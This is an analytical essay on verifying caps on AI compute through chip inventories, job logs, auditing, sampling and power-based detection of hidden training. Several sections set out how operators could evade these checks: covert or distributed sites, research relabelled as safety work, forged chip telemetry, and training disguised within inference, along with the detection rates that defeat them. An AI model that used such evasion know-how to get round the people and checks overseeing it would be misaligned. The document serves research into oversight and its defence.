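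Scher and Thiergart recommend concentrating on the chips because covert data centres may be hard to find and several sites can work together as one, while every advanced chip comes from one of a handful of factories. Koopmanschap and Barten add that only three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and that only ASML makes the lithography machines. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a registered building. Customs officers could compare a region's imports with the needs of its declared sites, and banks could flag unusual purchases. The US government already runs similar checks on arms exports under its Blue Lantern programme, both before it grants a licence and after the goods arrive.

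If all of that worked, one search for hidden sites would be enough, because no new chips could reach them and only the chips already sold would need to be found. Scher and colleagues argue for doing this search because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. They are responding to people who would skip it because new production will soon dwarf the old stock. A cluster large enough to break the rule today will be just as large in three years, even though it will make up a far smaller share of the world's compute, and better algorithms will let its owner do more with it.

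Chips that report their own position would make the count much easier to maintain. In the design that Scher and Thiergart describe, a chip answers signals from servers around the world, and the delay shows roughly how far away it is. But the chip signs its answers with a secret key, and anyone who extracted that key could fake the location. MIRI says that current chips can't protect the key from a well-resourced attacker.

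That leaves insiders, who can report a site of any size. Wasil and colleagues point to the whistleblower programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. In 2016, three people who reported misconduct at Merrill Lynch helped bring about a $415 million settlement, and whistleblower awards in the case came to $83 million. A government could set up a similar programme for AI quickly, but it can't know when anyone will use it. Wasil and colleagues also suggest interviewing staff regularly, in case an employer stops them from getting in touch.

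Much of this list was drawn up with hostile states in mind. A company in California can't order the local utility to keep quiet or close the airspace above its buildings. It also has little reason to build a secret data centre when it could rent chips in somebody else's. That building would be in plain view and on the provider's books, but a satellite image wouldn't show who was using the machines. For an audit under a law like SB 27, I expect cloud providers' customer records to matter more than overhead imagery.

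### How much could stay unmonitored

Researchers working from public information can identify the owners of most AI chips, but not the buildings that house them. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers sites with about 15% of the world's AI chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes a wider search that found more than 500 systems, with an estimated 10% to 20% of the capacity of all AI supercomputers. To identify owners, Epoch AI uses company statements, financial disclosures and analysts' estimates. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it has traced the owners of 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips (the figures appear to be H100-equivalents).

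Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, which would leave around a million unaccounted for, or 5% of the total. They treat that number as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The real maximum is probably far lower, since one owner is unlikely to have all the missing chips.

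Smuggling gives some idea of how many chips can get past a government trying to stop them. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 in breach of US export controls, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. On the export side, it added up the diverted or missing chips alleged in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then discounted the total for false or exaggerated allegations and scaled it up for undetected smuggling. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year. The first method gives a median of 530,000 and the second 700,000.

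The agreement is encouraging, but both ranges are very wide. The export-side estimate depends on the share of smuggling that is discovered, which Epoch AI puts at 10% to 80% in its main text but 10% to 60% in a note. The individual cases are also uncertain. In the largest, US prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, but explicitly allege in the indictment only that $510 million worth of servers reached China.

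The US government may have lost track of a smuggled chip, but the Chinese government could still find it and declare it under a treaty. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's compute at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips in other countries that Chinese companies use through the cloud. An inspector who counted every machine on Chinese soil would miss the chips in other countries.

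The most detailed plan for an international count is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. In this scenario, which the group recommends but does not predict, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo, gives the plan's main premise, which is that about 99% of the compute that matters for AI sits in large data centres that governments could declare. The AI Futures Project thinks the unmonitored share might be as low as 0.1%, the optimistic end of its 80% confidence interval.

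The table uses the capacity formula to show how much these percentages matter for a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents. It assumes, unrealistically, that one operator could use all the hidden chips for a single run at 40% utilisation.

| Estimate | Share of world stock | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A's optimistic bound | 0.1% | 20,000 | 6 × 10²⁵ |
| Compute outside large, declarable sites | 1% | 200,000 | 6 × 10²⁶ |
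| Smuggled into China by the end of 2025 | 3% | 660,000 | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| Chips that may remain unaccounted for | 5% | 1,000,000 | 3 × 10²⁷ |

Even the optimistic bound leaves enough undeclared chips for a training run six times the EU's threshold. The total stock is also growing, and in the AI Futures Project's scenario it reaches about 200 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2029, when 0.1% would be 200,000. One branch of the scenario includes a covert project with about 500,000, or 0.25% of the total. The group expects such a project to fall far behind because the declared projects have so much more compute. This is a good argument if the aim is to stop a cheat from overtaking everyone else, but it is less reassuring if the aim is to keep anyone from training a model above a fixed size.

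In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman doubts that the count would go so smoothly. The two governments would still have to trust each other's first declarations, and according to the plan's own assessment, core work on physical inspection has not started or is not on track. The 0.1% is best read as what a mature system might achieve. A rough audit that began next year would have to work with figures closer to those in the lower rows of the table.

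### Training spread over many small sites

All the methods that look for buildings work better on large ones, so a developer that could split a training run among many small sites would be harder to catch. Training used to need one large cluster because the chips have to exchange huge amounts of data, but researchers have been reducing that need. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 398*, reports a DeepMind method that cuts the bandwidth required for training across separate sites by a factor of 100, and points out that much AI policy assumes that watching large data centres is enough.

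Each small site uses little power, needs few staff and has no distinctive cooling. If inspectors find one, its owner can offer an innocent explanation, and there may be nothing in the room to show that it belongs to something larger. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres, since several with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together do a large run.

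MIRI found that its own draft treaty had this weakness. The treaty already prohibited unregistered chips from working together over a network, but MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that prohibiting this is not the same as enforcing it. After simulating such networks, MIRI added a second registration limit of 1,280 GB of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. It calculates that secretly training a frontier-scale model would then cost nearly twice as much and require five times as many sites.

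MIRI gives three reasons to think somebody would notice the network. Governments would already have located most existing chips when the treaty began, so few would be available. The network would need tens of thousands of sites, all visited by technicians, and any technician might report it. A surprise inspection of one site might also produce evidence that led to the rest.

The number of technicians involved is the most convincing reason, because so many people can rarely keep a secret, however small or ordinary each site looks. The first reason assumes that the original search for chips went well, which is what is in doubt, and the third depends on inspectors finding a site. The simulation also extrapolates from published experiments to networks much larger than anyone has tried.

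MIRI's argument is about frontier-scale models, but its treaty sets a far lower threshold. By the capacity formula, 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 80 H100s for a year. Splitting the work would waste some of the chips' capacity, but the operator would still need only a modest number of sites and perhaps a handful of trusted people. A search that depends on somebody talking is much less likely to catch an operation of that size.

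## Accounting for how the chips were used

A company with 100,000 chips has 33.6 million GPU-hours to account for every two weeks. The auditor gets that total by counting the chips, but has a harder time establishing how the company used those hours.

The most detailed procedure for finding out how the chips were used is the version of VCAD that Dean and Larsen published in November 2026. The company logs every job, sorts the jobs into categories and publishes the totals, and an outside auditor then verifies them.

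### Logging every job

Each entry in the log records how many GPU-hours a job used, on which type of chip, when, and who ran it. The other details depend on the kind of work. Dean and Larsen illustrate the log with some invented entries:

| Kind of work | Who ran it | Chip | GPU-hours | Model | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R&D | A researcher | Nvidia GB200 | 96,000 | – | Training code and a web dataset |
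| Serving customers | A customer's API key | Google TPU v7 | 310 | m5 | 41 million tokens |
| Serving customers | A user account | Amazon Trainium2 | 0.4 | m5-mini | 52,000 tokens |
| Internal inference | A company API key | Nvidia H100 | 45 | m6-preview | 6.2 million tokens |
| Monitoring | The safeguards team | Nvidia H100 | 8 | A misuse classifier | 41 million tokens |
| R&D | Another researcher | Nvidia GB200 | 12,400 | – | Evaluation code and practice tasks |

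(An API key is the credential that a program uses to call a model, and a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.)

The model column matters most under a deployment lag. If m6-preview is too new for the company to use in its own research, the fourth entry needs an explanation. Because AI agents now launch experiments themselves, each R&D entry would also record which agent started the job and which further jobs and agents the job started. An auditor could follow these records from an innocent-looking internal chat to the training run it led to.

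Some entries can be checked against others. The misuse classifier read 41 million tokens, the same number as the first customer's traffic contained. Each of the three inference entries works out to roughly 130,000 tokens per GPU-hour. Real rates would vary with the model and the chip, but if one customer's traffic produced a tenth as many tokens per GPU-hour as similar traffic, the auditor should ask what else those chips were used for.

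The largest job, listed first, used 240,000 times as many GPU-hours as the smallest, so an auditor can learn a lot by reading from the top. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors under an international agreement pick out the jobs using the most compute and examine whether they are capabilities research. A company could respond by splitting a big job into small ones, so the auditor has to group entries by owner, dataset and launching agent before deciding which are large.

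### From the log to a public report

The company next converts its GPU-hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalent hours. This can greatly change the share of compute attributed to each use. Epoch AI rates a GB200 at 2.53 H100-equivalents. If a company runs research on 1,000 GB200s and serves customers on 1,000 H100s, research takes 50% of its GPU-hours but 72% of its H100-equivalent hours.

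AI classifiers and human reviewers then sort the jobs into capabilities R&D and everything else. Dean and Larsen define capabilities R&D to include experiments on algorithms and data, generating and filtering training data, and training itself. They also include internal inference that serves any of these purposes, such as the practice attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning. The company separately estimates how much compute stood idle.

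Dean and Larsen show what the result might look like for one company, before and after it moves compute away from capabilities R&D. All the figures are invented.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with output that feeds training | 2% | 1% |
| Safeguards that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other R&D, such as safety research | 4% | 11% |
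| Idle | 7% | 7% |

(The 1% follows from an estimate of 20% for total capabilities compute in the second case.) Safeguards use about a fifth as much compute as serving customers in both columns, which makes sense if the classifiers read customers' traffic. An auditor could monitor ratios like this one. If safeguards compute doubled while customer traffic stayed flat, some of the increase might be research reported as safeguards.

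Dean and Larsen suggest publishing such a breakdown every two weeks, along with the method, the chip-conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. The company would also describe perhaps 30 of its non-capabilities projects, chosen at random, with larger projects more likely to be picked. These descriptions are a clever addition because outside researchers can't inspect the log but may well recognise a "safety" project that looks like an attempt to build a better model.

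The report should go through a channel that punishes false statements. Dean and Larsen would start with the safety framework that SB 53 requires of large developers in California, then move to financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation with real penalties. They expect this to prompt a lot of internal checking, because a chief executive and board who are liable for a number will want to know that it is right. Executives could still lie, and staff could hide things from them. Dean and Larsen also worry that a company might start using outside compute, or labelling capabilities work as something else, without anyone setting out to deceive. They want each report to state explicitly that the company is doing neither, so that somebody can be held responsible for a specific claim.

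### What is known about real companies

Real breakdowns are much less complete. The best recent figure is Anthropic's estimate that safety work used about 6% of its AI R&D compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). This is a share of R&D compute, so safety's share of all Anthropic's compute must be smaller. In Dean and Larsen's imaginary company, other R&D is 4 points out of 68, or 5.9%, which is close to Anthropic's 6%.

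Anthropic's estimate is self-reported and covers one company for one week. Anthropic plans to bring in embedded evaluators, who would monitor the figure in future. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company described compute as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI R&D. According to Park's Korean summary, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), outside verification of the compute figure would require Anthropic to publish its category definitions and someone to rerun its classifier on a random sample of the records. A rerun would catch a false total but not a classifier that consistently mistakes capabilities work for safety work, so people also have to read some of the jobs.

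The evidence on how compute is divided between research and customers is indirect. Epoch AI reports that most of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went to research and training. It also estimates that Claude models offered through other companies' cloud services brought in 20% to 25% of Anthropic's inference revenue and used roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute. If revenue is a fair guide to compute use, all customer inference together used roughly 40% to 50%. That is about twice the share in Dean and Larsen's first column, so their example is not a reliable description of Anthropic.

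Comparing companies is even harder, because they account for those cloud services differently. Anthropic pays for the chips that run its models on its partners' services and books all the revenue. OpenAI did not pay for the chips that Microsoft used to sell access to OpenAI's models, and before 2026 it booked only a fifth of the revenue. Epoch AI follows each company's accounting and thinks this choice could shift its compute estimates by 10% to 25%.

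Under a cap on the share of compute used for R&D, counting a partner's chips in a developer's total can affect whether the developer complies. Suppose a developer uses 15% of its compute for R&D, and a partner runs the developer's models on chips that provide a quarter as much compute as the developer's own. If the developer may add the partner's chips to its total, its R&D share falls to 12% without any change in its research. Epoch AI notes that a developer may have no operational control over such chips and so be unable to move them to research. That is a good reason to leave them out of the total.

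### Balancing the log against the chips

The log can be accurate line by line and still omit jobs. To test for that, the auditor adds up the hours and compares them with the hours the declared chips could have supplied:

available GPU-hours = logged hours + idle hours + unexplained hours.

For 100,000 H100s over two weeks, the left side is 33.6 million chip-hours. If the log accounts for 30.2 million and maintenance records show 2.4 million idle, 1 million chip-hours are unexplained, or 3% of the total. At 40% efficiency, that is enough for about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A single gap this large is above the limit in MIRI's draft treaty but far below the EU's threshold. If the same gap appeared in every report for a year, the total would be nearly four times the EU's threshold.

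An auditor should accept an hour as idle only if some record other than the job log shows it, such as a repair ticket, an installation date or a power reading. A company could instead calculate idle hours by subtracting the logged hours from the available ones, but then the totals would match no matter what it had left out of the log.

Many gaps will have ordinary explanations. If 6,000 of the 100,000 chips arrived halfway through the fortnight, they could have supplied only half their hours, which alone would account for the missing million hours. If a log shows more hours than the chips could have supplied, it may contain duplicates, or the company may have used chips it did not declare. The auditor should do this calculation separately for each site and type of chip, before converting anything, because a surplus on one cluster could otherwise cancel out a shortfall on another.

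Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's computing capacity from two separate records, and the results agreed closely for the end of 2025 but not for the end of 2024. For 2025, the estimate based on OpenAI's disclosed electrical capacity is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, and the estimate based on reported spending on cloud services is 1.64 million. For 2024, the power method gives 384,000 and the spending method gives 506,000. One reason for the gap is that spending covers a whole year while the power figure describes a single date, so Epoch AI had to guess how fast spending rose during the year. The close match for 2025 may be partly luck, since both estimates have wide error ranges.

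A comparison of Anthropic and OpenAI produced a bigger discrepancy. OpenAI told investors in a memo that Anthropic's data centre capacity was about three quarters of its own at the end of 2025, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud compute that year. Epoch AI offers several innocent explanations. Anthropic's capacity may have grown late in the year, it may pay less for the Google and Amazon chips it uses, some of those chips may draw more power for the same work, or the two sources may have counted different things. OpenAI was also estimating a competitor's capacity. An auditor with the contracts and delivery dates could test most of these explanations quickly. If none explained the discrepancy, the auditor would have reason to search for missing chips or jobs, but not proof that anyone had broken a rule.

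### Jobs that are hard to classify

Suppose a team trains a model to stop cheating on programming tests, and the model becomes more honest and also writes better code. Dean and Larsen would count the whole job as capabilities work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also lean towards overcounting. They think counting a harmless job as capabilities work is much more acceptable than missing one that speeds up AI progress, and they don't much care how the definition treats jobs that use little compute.

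Westover and Sheffield consider it infeasible to measure whether each job improves a model. They instead want categories on which reasonable experts would mostly agree, and which would still slow progress if companies reshaped their work to fit them. The simplest definition that meets both conditions would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work. They reject it because they think companies should be able to use their remaining compute for safety, and because public access to models spreads power and information about what the models can do. If the boundaries prove too hard to police, they would consider dropping the exemptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development.

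The AI Futures Project would rather avoid the classification by making companies publish their safety work. Researchers could ask auditors for permission to withhold particular details, and the auditors would see the full records and make sure that any capabilities progress was published. The group also describes a version without publication, in which auditors confirm that a job is safety research and estimate how much the company would gain by building the results into its best models. That sounds harder than sorting jobs into two categories, because the auditors would have to judge how much an idea would help before the company had tried it at full scale.

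**Customer traffic** can become capabilities work if the company later trains on it. In VCAD, each inference entry records whether the output feeds into training, including output that the company paraphrases first. But a report published every two weeks can only describe what the company has done so far. If the company serves a conversation in March and trains on it in August, the March report will have listed those hours as customer service. The training job's list of datasets should reveal the connection, and the company could then correct the earlier report. The corrections could be large. If a company uses 60% of its compute to serve customers and later trains on a tenth of that traffic, six percentage points of its total compute would move from customer service to capabilities work.

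A ban on training with customer data, which the AI Futures Project favours, would save the auditor from tracing all this. It would also deprive honest companies of training data they use openly.

For customers with zero data retention, a model provider does not store prompts and outputs, subject to exceptions that vary between providers, as Robinson (2026) explains in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*. Dean and Larsen's log would still contain the account, model, chip, time and number of tokens for this traffic, but no transcript. The auditor could confirm from contracts and payments that the customer exists, but would find it much harder to tell whether the customer was writing legal briefs or doing AI research that would go back to the developer.

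In November 2026 the cloud company Vercel introduced a label for AI model providers whose zero-retention claims, meaning claims to keep no customer data, have passed an outside audit. Lagonsin (2026), in *Vercel adds audited ZDR label for AI model providers*, reports that a security firm must examine the provider's code and infrastructure, test how it handles live traffic, and publish the findings. Three providers have started their audits. Such an audit would help a compute auditor because a developer that deletes its customers' text can't train on it later, but it wouldn't show what the customers used the model for.

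The amount of unreadable traffic might fall for other reasons. Robinson reports that the US Justice Department, in guidance of 3 December, asks prosecutors to consider whether a company's records allow a reliable account of what its AI did, and whether the company can justify zero data retention. The guidance creates no new legal duties, but a cautious company may keep more records because of it.

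**Work done by outside firms** doesn't appear in the developer's log of GPU-hours. A developer could pay another company to generate training data, or to run a model through reinforcement-learning tasks and return the graded results. The AI Futures Project would prefer that the rule forbid such purchases. If the rule allows them, the auditor can look for them in supplier invoices and in the datasets that training jobs used, then count the estimated compute as the developer's.

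An auditor can use the price of a purchase from a supplier to estimate roughly how much compute to count. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic paid around $1.95 per H100-equivalent hour in 2024. At that rate, $20 million would buy about 10 million hours, nearly 5% of what 100,000 H100s can supply in 90 days. But much of the money might have paid for human experts, so the auditor would need to see what the supplier delivered and perhaps the supplier's own compute records. It is far harder for a developer to grant access to those records than to its own log.

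### Where the 6% comes from

Dean and Larsen do not think the basic procedure is good enough to verify a slowdown. A company that publishes its compute figures voluntarily has little to gain by falsifying them, but once a cap limits its research, it has a strong incentive to disguise research as other work. Dean and Larsen's diagram of the process shows seven attacks. Five occur between the chips and the log. The other two, outside compute and misclassification, occur between the log and the published totals, and the hard cases above make misclassification easy to hide.

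They argue that additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6% even under that pressure. This most likely means six percentage points of a company's total compute, since every line of the disclosure is a share of that total. If it meant 6% of the reported R&D figure, the margin of error for a company at a 15% cap would be only 0.9 points. At the invented company, customer traffic that feeds training uses more than twice that much compute, and classifying it is only one of many judgements the auditor has to make.

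No series of trial audits has shown that auditors can achieve an error of 6%. Dean and Larsen published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they say they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal. A better test would have one team plant false entries in a company's log and a second team try to find them without knowing where they were. Until somebody does that, a regulator should ask what would happen if the true error were 10%.

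Repeated audits won't average the error away either. Honest mistakes may partly cancel out from one fortnight to the next, but a company that has found a way to hide research will use it every time, so the resulting error will always be in the same direction. The amounts are also large. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Six per cent of that is about $600 million, more than the $433 million the company spent in all of 2023.

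### Who does the checking

An auditor who receives only the finished disclosure can check little more than whether the figures add up. To verify how the chips were used, the auditor needs the underlying log, the instructions given to the classifier that sorted it, a record of the classifier's errors, the chip inventory, the cloud contracts and access to the people who ran the jobs. *Frontier AI Auditing* includes compute allocation in the non-public information that auditors should see, along with governance records and interviews with staff. The AI Futures Project wants auditors to have the same access as privileged employees.

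Companies have good reasons to worry about sharing a complete log of their experiments, since a competitor could learn from it what they are trying and how much they are investing in it. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests showing the most sensitive material only to part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement, or using AI to summarise records that are too sensitive to share. Summaries are riskier in a compute audit than in most others. If the company controls the model that writes them, the auditor is again relying on the company's account.

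The paper's four assurance levels help show how much an audit can guarantee. The first is the best of current practice, which the paper recommends as a starting point for frontier AI generally. The second is the paper's near-term goal for the leading developers. At this level, auditors get more non-public information, rely less on what the company tells them and examine the company as a whole. A VCAD audit with full access to the log would fit here. The third and fourth levels aren't yet technically or organisationally feasible, and auditors can rule out material deception only at the fourth.

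This is in tension with Dean and Larsen's hope of a 6% error despite determined cheating. If nobody can yet rule out material deception, an auditor can't guarantee any upper limit on the error. The two positions are easier to reconcile if six points of hidden research don't count as material, which is defensible under a 15% cap but not under a ban. Even then, the auditor could say only that the error is probably within the limit.

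Independence may be harder to secure than access. Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, and an auditor that depends on a handful of frontier developers for its income will hesitate to accuse one of them. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between auditing and industry in either direction. It also urges work on other ways of paying auditors. For a compute cap, the regulator could assign the auditors and fund them through a levy on all the covered companies, which would remove the most obvious conflict of interest.

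The auditors also need an unusual mix of skills: enough accounting to reconcile invoices with chips and notice a leasing contract signed by a subsidiary, and enough machine learning to recognise when a job labelled as an evaluation is really training a model. The paper suggests that firms missing some of this expertise join forces or subcontract. Many of the people best able to read a frontier company's experiments work at one or have recently left, and long waiting periods would exclude them.

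The workload is also a concern, since five companies reporting every two weeks would produce 130 disclosures a year. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that some findings can become misleading within days or weeks. It recommends automated monitoring for fast-changing information, periodic in-depth reviews for the rest, and an extra review after a major event such as a new release. In a compute audit, software could check that the hours in every report add up, while people examined the largest jobs and a selection of the others. The inventory and contracts might need a full review only every few months, unless the company opened a new site or signed a large new lease.

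## Testing the company's records

A frontier developer's log can contain millions of entries, all written by the company. The auditor can thoroughly check only a small sample of them, and needs evidence that the company didn't create to do so.

### Sampling the log

Suppose that a share f of the logged compute is misreported, and that a check on a false entry exposes it with probability d. A randomly chosen check then finds a false entry with probability fd, and n independent checks find at least one with probability

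1 − (1 − fd)ⁿ.

The table shows this for 30 checks, about the number of projects that Dean and Larsen would have a company describe in each report.

| Share misreported (f) | Chance that a check exposes a false entry (d) | Chance that 30 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 79% | 59 |
| 5% | 50% | 53% | 119 |
| 1% | 100% | 26% | 299 |
| 1% | 50% | 14% | 598 |

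Thirty checks are reasonably good at detecting a 5% violation but poor at detecting a 1% violation. If they find nothing and d is 100%, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that less than 9.5% of the compute was misreported. If d is 50%, that limit doubles to 19%. At a company with 100,000 H100s, 1% of two weeks' compute is about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. Hiding that much would let the company exceed a 15% R&D cap only slightly, but it is half the compute of the largest run that MIRI's draft treaty would allow.

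The auditor can improve these odds by choosing the sample well. The auditor should pick GPU-hours at random and examine the job each one belongs to, because picking entries at random would return mostly customers' short chats. Under a cap, the company gains by labelling research as something else, so most of the draws should come from compute that it did not report as R&D. If the company reports 15% of its compute as R&D and hides another 6% of the total, about 7% of the compute not reported as R&D is mislabelled. Thirty checks then have an 89% chance of finding some of it if d is 100%, or a 66% chance if d is 50%.

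The company also has to hand over the log before it learns which entries the auditor will pick, or it could alter just those. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from MIRI, proposes random sampling from records that the company has already committed to. One way to commit is to give the auditor a digital fingerprint of the whole log, which would no longer match if somebody edited an entry.

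Small violations become riskier for the company the longer they continue. At thirty checks a fortnight, or 780 a year, a company that misreported 1% of its compute all year would have only a 2% chance of passing every check, even with d at 50%. But this calculation assumes the checks are independent. A cover story that satisfies an auditor in January will probably satisfy the same auditor in June, and more checks won't help if one disguise is good enough to bring d close to zero.

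Shavit worked out a similar sum for chips. If a hidden run needs H FLOP and lasts T days, the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part in it is at least

H ÷ (a × T × C),

where a is the number of FLOP one chip performs in a day and C is the number of chips the company has. Among 100,000 H100s at 40% efficiency, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP occupies 3.2% of the chips if it takes 90 days and 0.8% if it takes 360. The slower run is harder to find in any one inspection but has to survive four times as many. In both cases, examining 31 random chips a month gives about a 95% chance of picking at least one that took part, so a company gains almost nothing by going slowly. This works only with the memory snapshots in Shavit's scheme, though. Without them, an inspector can see only what a chip is doing at the time.

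### How training differs from inference

Physical measurements can raise d because training and inference load the hardware differently. In each training step, the chip runs a batch of examples through the model (the forward pass), calculates how each weight contributed to the errors (the backward pass), and adjusts the weights (the optimiser update). Inference needs only the forward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, and during the optimiser update the chip mostly waits for data from memory, so its power draw briefly dips.

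When thousands of chips train one model, they all calculate at the same time and then exchange results. Their power draw drops by about 30% during each exchange, roughly once a second. Inference has no such regular pattern. *AI Load Dynamics* (2025) describes how requests often arrive in bursts that swing a chip between idle and nearly full power. The server also keeps adding and removing requests.

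Training a model and running a finished one also produce different network traffic. Chips that train a model together must exchange large updates at every step, whereas the text going into and out of a finished model uses very little bandwidth. Scher and Thiergart consider this difference promising enough to base limits on it. The network taps that Baker and colleagues propose would let an auditor compare this traffic with the work the company declared, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware.

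The easiest measurements to collect come from counters already built into the chips. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine of these counters once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, in 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. Over five rounds, they then devised ways to disguise training and tested the classifier on kinds of disguise it had not been trained on. It still detected at least 90% of the training in 15 of the 20 families of disguise, but its accuracy on the hardest workloads was only 43% to 87%.

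A company that runs its own machines could also forge the readings, since they pass through its software. A customer who rents chips has less control over them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, so an auditor might get usable readings from the cloud providers, as long as the developer doesn't control the system software on the rented machines.

An auditor's own sensor avoids that problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces. A classifier using these traces separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on AI models it had not seen before. They also tested four ways to disguise training. After learning from other disguises, the classifier caught at least 99% of training under three of the four.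 It missed much more under the fourth, which mixed small amounts of training into inference, but adding a rule that checks for the dip in current during the optimiser update raised detection to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

Installing a single power meter for a large data centre would take far less work than putting a probe on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested such a meter in simulation by searching five-minute stretches of power data for the rhythm of training. With a 1% false-alarm rate, the method found at least 96% of undisguised training runs, even when the rhythm drifted. The meter has to take at least two readings a second. If each reading averages over a full second, detection falls to about a third, so the power records that a site keeps for billing would probably be useless for this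 purpose.

The most effective disguise tested hid training in 73% of the five-minute stretches. Over a full day of 288 stretches, 13% of the runs went undetected. Almost none would have if each stretch had been an independent check, but nearly all of the undetected runs were hidden so well that the test would not have caught them however long it ran. In small-scale training, however, this disguise required 93% more compute to reach the same result.

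All of this evidence is synthetic, and Kimpson and colleagues built the inference half of the simulation themselves without checking it against measured power data. Real sites may also have batteries that smooth the load for the grid, in which case the meter would have to go between the batteries and the chips.

Power data is much less useful for measuring how much work the chips did. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much the energy used by an operation varies with the data, the number format and the state of the chip. In the worst case, a power reading could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work might use a faster number format. The 116% is a theoretical ceiling, but they hid 41% in a test. The ceiling falls to about 6% if the auditor can rerun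 the declared work and several other conditions hold. One of these is that the auditor can observe the chips' clock speed, and nobody can yet deploy a way to do that. An auditor should therefore not treat plausible power data as confirming the totals in the log.

### Kimpson's experiment

Unlike the classifiers above, which all learned from examples of training, Kimpson's monitor learned only from permitted work, so the auditor doesn't have to anticipate every way of disguising training. The monitor caught all 188 hidden episodes of training, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds.

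A probe on the power supply of one H200 recorded 23.4 hours of current over several days. The permitted work was idling, reading prompts and generating text. Kimpson fitted the monitor to some recordings of this work and used others to set the alarm level. The monitor scored overlapping five-second windows and raised an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows looked unfamiliar.

The 188 episodes lasted from five seconds to four minutes. In 47 of them, an alarm was already on at the start, and Kimpson counted these as detected. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of training windows under each of five disguises. But all 188 episodes used the same disguise, alternating training with inference, so they don't show how quickly the monitor would detect the other four.

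The false-alarm figure, one in 8.8 hours of declared work, is also a weak guide to the rate during inference. The GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours, including when the alarm occurred, and generated text for only 28 minutes. With so short a test, the true rate during inference could be as high as six an hour. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 11,000 an hour at a site with 100,000 chips. Putting probes on only 300 randomly chosen chips would reduce that to about 34 an hour, but the operator might be able to see which chips had probes.

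The recordings of permitted work, which Kimpson calls the reference, can fail in two ways. If somebody forgets to record one kind of permitted work, the monitor raises alarms whenever it occurs. This failure is hard to miss: a monitor whose reference included only text generation was in alarm 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. If the operator runs training while the auditor is recording, the monitor can learn to accept training, or its alarm level can be set too high to catch it. The monitor then misses hidden training but, like a working monitor, raises no alarms during permitted work.

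An auditor can test for this by running known training and checking whether the monitor flags it. In one case, a working monitor flagged all of it and a faulty one flagged 0.17%. But some corrupted monitors caught obvious training and missed a disguised run, so the test has to include disguised training too. The auditor also has to witness the reference recording and repeat it on several days. A reference that Kimpson made from a few minutes of one day's inference wrongly flagged 29% of inference on other days.

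Kimpson used one GPU and one model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by frontier standards. The operator's disguises did not adapt to the monitor. In a working data centre, a developer serves many models to customers whose demands change by the hour, and the reference would have to cover all those models and changes in demand. Nobody has tested how large the reference would become, or whether one probe could monitor several chips.

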